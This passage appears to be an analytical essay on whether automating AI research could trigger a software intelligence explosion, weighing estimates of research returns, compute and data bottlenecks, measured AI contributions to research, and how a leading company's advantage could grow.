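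One correction to such estimates raises *r*, and another lowers it. Many of the estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, but Ho, writing for Epoch AI, now thinks it improves about tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, this change raises *r* from 1 to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

The other correction is for scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits grew in the past because developers kept buying more compute. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays nearly fixed. Using Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. On a logarithmic scale, about half the progress disappears. Halving an *r* of 2.1 gives 1.05, so the two corrections almost cancel, and the result is again too close to 1 to be conclusive. Even the 155-fold gain came mostly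 from the switch to the transformer, and an explosion would need new discoveries of that kind.

Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may reveal new methods that nobody could have recognised with less. If companies automate research only after another enormous increase in hardware, their AI systems might have many such methods to discover. Ho nevertheless thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before he studied the question, mainly because he expects a shortage of compute to limit it. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

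### Experiments need hardware

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company runs 1,000 times as many researchers on the same hardware, each has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a case in which compute supplies two-thirds of the input to research and labour supplies one-third. Doubling the workforce without adding compute then multiplies effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This cuts *r* to about a third of its previous value, so even an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6, well below 1.

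Experiments take up a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its products and the rest for experiments. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, adding researchers without more compute eventually achieves nothing. They describe one attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute, and it was inconclusive.

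Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past discoveries needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's open models, and added up the operations used for the experiments in each original paper. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics processors. The compute for a single training run of 10²⁶ operations could repeat those experiments 2.5 million times. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could still take many chips.

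These figures make the compute objection look weaker, but Barnett counted only published experiments, so his totals omit failed ideas, companies' private discoveries, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They also omit everything after pretraining. The compute used to develop innovations that needed more than a negligible amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

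Many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones, and others show their value only at scale. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. An AI system doing research in 2019 could have had the idea and had no way of knowing it was good. Better methods of predicting how large models will perform from results in small ones would reduce this problem, and AI systems could work on finding those methods.

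Waiting for training runs to finish could also slow progress. The largest runs can take three months or more, however many researchers a company has. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving one model through later stages of training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much that would help.

### Training needs data

Much of the recent progress in language models has come from better data, and AI systems may find it hard to keep improving the data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that from 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts may also have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

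Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that more efficient software needs less data as well as less compute, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It accepts that better data will be harder to produce. Today companies pay experts to demonstrate their work, and turn software that people wrote into training tasks. To go beyond the best human work, AI systems would have to make their own examples, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. This is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

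Another difficulty is that AI systems learned current methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. When they invent a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for it, and they learn less from a few examples than people do. They might therefore match human researchers on old methods but fall behind on new ones. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI systems could make up for this by writing many examples themselves or by finding ways to learn from fewer.

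Forethought's main answer is that both difficulties make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling in the table took 50% longer, the first three doublings with an *r* of 1.5 would take 9, 7.1 and 5.7 months instead of 6, 4.8 and 3.8. Progress would start more slowly but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

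This answer depends on the handicap staying constant. With an *r* of 1.5, acceleration stops if data shortages make each doubling 26% harder than the last, on top of the diminishing returns already in the model. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap but has no measurements. It also concedes that a lack of data could delay the automation of research, since there are far fewer records of good research judgement than of good code.

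### How much research AI systems already do

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

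Tests of particular skills support the same conclusion. In METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models usually match or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This matters for the compute objection, because a company that needed half as many experiments to learn the same things would in effect double its supply of chips for experiments. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

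The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of a fixed list of tasks and those tasks no longer took up any staff time, the staff would finish the list 1.35 times as fast. They might also spend the time saved on work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the Mythos model. Taken literally, the figure means that AI helped the company as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. Even a gain that large would speed up overall progress much less. Redwood Research estimates the effect with a formula in which

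speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45.

If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress becomes only about 1.75 times as fast, because about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. The exponents behind these estimates are guesses. Overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast if the exponent for staff were 0.7, and 1.35 times as fast if it were 0.3.

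Davidson now attributes a doubling in the speed of progress to AI labour, but this would be an explosion only if the faster progress led to further increases in speed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since companies began using coding agents. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

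They also expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the parts it can't improve limit progress. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and improving it further can never bring the total cut above 50%. Progress would jump and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process. Spurts are most likely in work whose results computers can check easily, such as making existing code run faster, and less likely in designing new architectures.

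### Feedback loops and leads

Many technologies help improve themselves. For example, engineers use computers to design better computer chips, yet no chip company has taken over the world economy. AI Impacts argues that such feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else, so a feedback loop in AI is not enough reason to expect an explosion. Hanson replies similarly, but adds that when better software makes software easier to write, competitors benefit too.

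AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Some models now do, at least when *r* is above 1 and compute is not a severe constraint. Chan and colleagues also give a reason why AI might differ from chips. Better chips help engineers with only part of their work. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't become more than ten times as fast. AI systems could eventually do all of the work, which would remove that limit.

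This answers AI Impacts better than it answers Hanson, because rivals could automate their research too. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one four months behind the other, and neither copies the other. The delay stays at four months, but how much progress the leader makes in that time depends on *r*. The table uses the same starting speed as before.

| *r* | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Leader's advantage once its software is 1,024 times as efficient |
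|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.6 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 14 times |

A 14-fold advantage in software efficiency could satisfy Hanson's condition that the leader must innovate faster than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader owns 15% of the world's AI chips and everyone else is four months behind. Its AI systems would do less than a third as much research as all the others combined if its software were 1.6 times as efficient as theirs, but more than twice as much if it were 14 times as efficient. The leader starts to do more research than the rest of the world when its software is about six times as efficient, and it can reach that point without a large discovery.

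Copying could prevent this, but only if it speeds up too. If the leader's discoveries still take four months to reach its rivals, each one will be long out of date when it arrives. If the rivals' own AI systems can reconstruct a method in days from a rumour or a published result, the delay shrinks and the advantage may never reach 14 times. The leader might also lose fewer secrets when staff leave, since they may not know most of what the AI systems have found. But a rival that stole the model itself would benefit from hundreds of small improvements at once.

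A company far ahead in AI software might not be as far ahead in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy, and progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities but not the broader ones. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in areas such as cyberspace, where AI systems can act at machine speed. In biology or manufacturing, the leader would still have to wait for experiments, materials and factories, which would give its rivals more time to catch up.
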